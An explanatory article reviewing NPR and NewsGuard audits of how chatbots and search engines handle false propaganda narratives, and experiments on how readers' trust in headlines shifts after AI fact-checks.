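In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, compared how well chatbots and search engines handle false claims, with NewsGuard's help. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes 30 questions about 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each narrative, one question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

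The researchers put the questions to six chatbots with internet access, which debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. One of Meta AI's answers failed because it treated a fabricated magazine report as genuine and raised doubts only in its sixth paragraph.

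NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A failure was a chatbot answer that didn't challenge the narrative at all, or a first page of search results where every relevant link repeated it uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, even though this rule was generous to search engines. A page passed with one accurate link, although a user might click on a different one.

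The AI summaries above search results failed to debunk narratives more often than the links below them did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result comes from few answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

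NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with chatbots. That interest is unlikely to explain the result of this test, because the chatbots did well. It is a better reason to be cautious about NewsGuard's own audits, which have produced more alarming headlines.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began to search the web. The share they answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Counting only the questions they answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than double.

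In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR found a similar rate six months later, although with different questions. The rate may have fallen since August 2025, but each audit uses whatever false claims are in the news at the time, and the January audit used only ten. A slightly easier set of claims could produce the same drop.

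### How readers respond to AI fact-checks

A chatbot's answer can help or harm readers only if they believe it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that answered without looking anything up, while others saw fact-checks by humans or none. Half the participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the other half decided whether they would share them.

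ChatGPT's verdicts were much better for false headlines than for true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in the true ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed the gap by 4.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

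The harm was clearer where ChatGPT had failed. When it called true headlines false, belief in them fell by 13 points. When it was unsure about false headlines, belief in them rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. The second result rests on only two headlines. The fact-checks' one clear benefit for sharing was that people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed.

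Newer chatbots that search the web make fewer of these mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One chatbot searched only left-leaning news outlets and was told to write from a left-leaning viewpoint, and the other was set up the same way for the right. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source, such as Snopes, where possible. The chatbots judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and whether the headlines were true.

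Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. Their trust moved towards the verdict whether or not the verdict was right:

| Average change in trust | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
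| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

In the first experiment, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust in it by 0.93 points, and a wrong verdict lowered trust by 0.96 points. The benefit therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a chatbot correctly confirmed 80% of true headlines and called the other 20% false, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.55 points on average (0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96). ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 15% of true headlines and called 20% false. If readers reacted the same way, these verdicts would lower trust by 0.05 points on average, even before counting the headlines it was unsure about.

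The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference to how far people followed it. Its correct verdicts on false headlines worked about as well when it seemed politically distant from participants. For true headlines that went against a participant's politics, trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant, but this effect was small and appeared only in the first experiment.

People preferred a chatbot that shared their views. In the second experiment, which let participants choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. That choice would matter more if one chatbot were much less accurate than the other, because people tend to follow wrong verdicts too.

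The experiments may overstate a chatbot's effect in daily life. Every participant had to ask the chatbot at least one question about each headline and then rated the headline again straight away. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change might have come from answering the same question again. He and colleagues also point out that they had set up both chatbots specifically for fact-checking. A general-purpose chatbot that doesn't have to consult registers may be wrong more often, and its users might trust it just as much.
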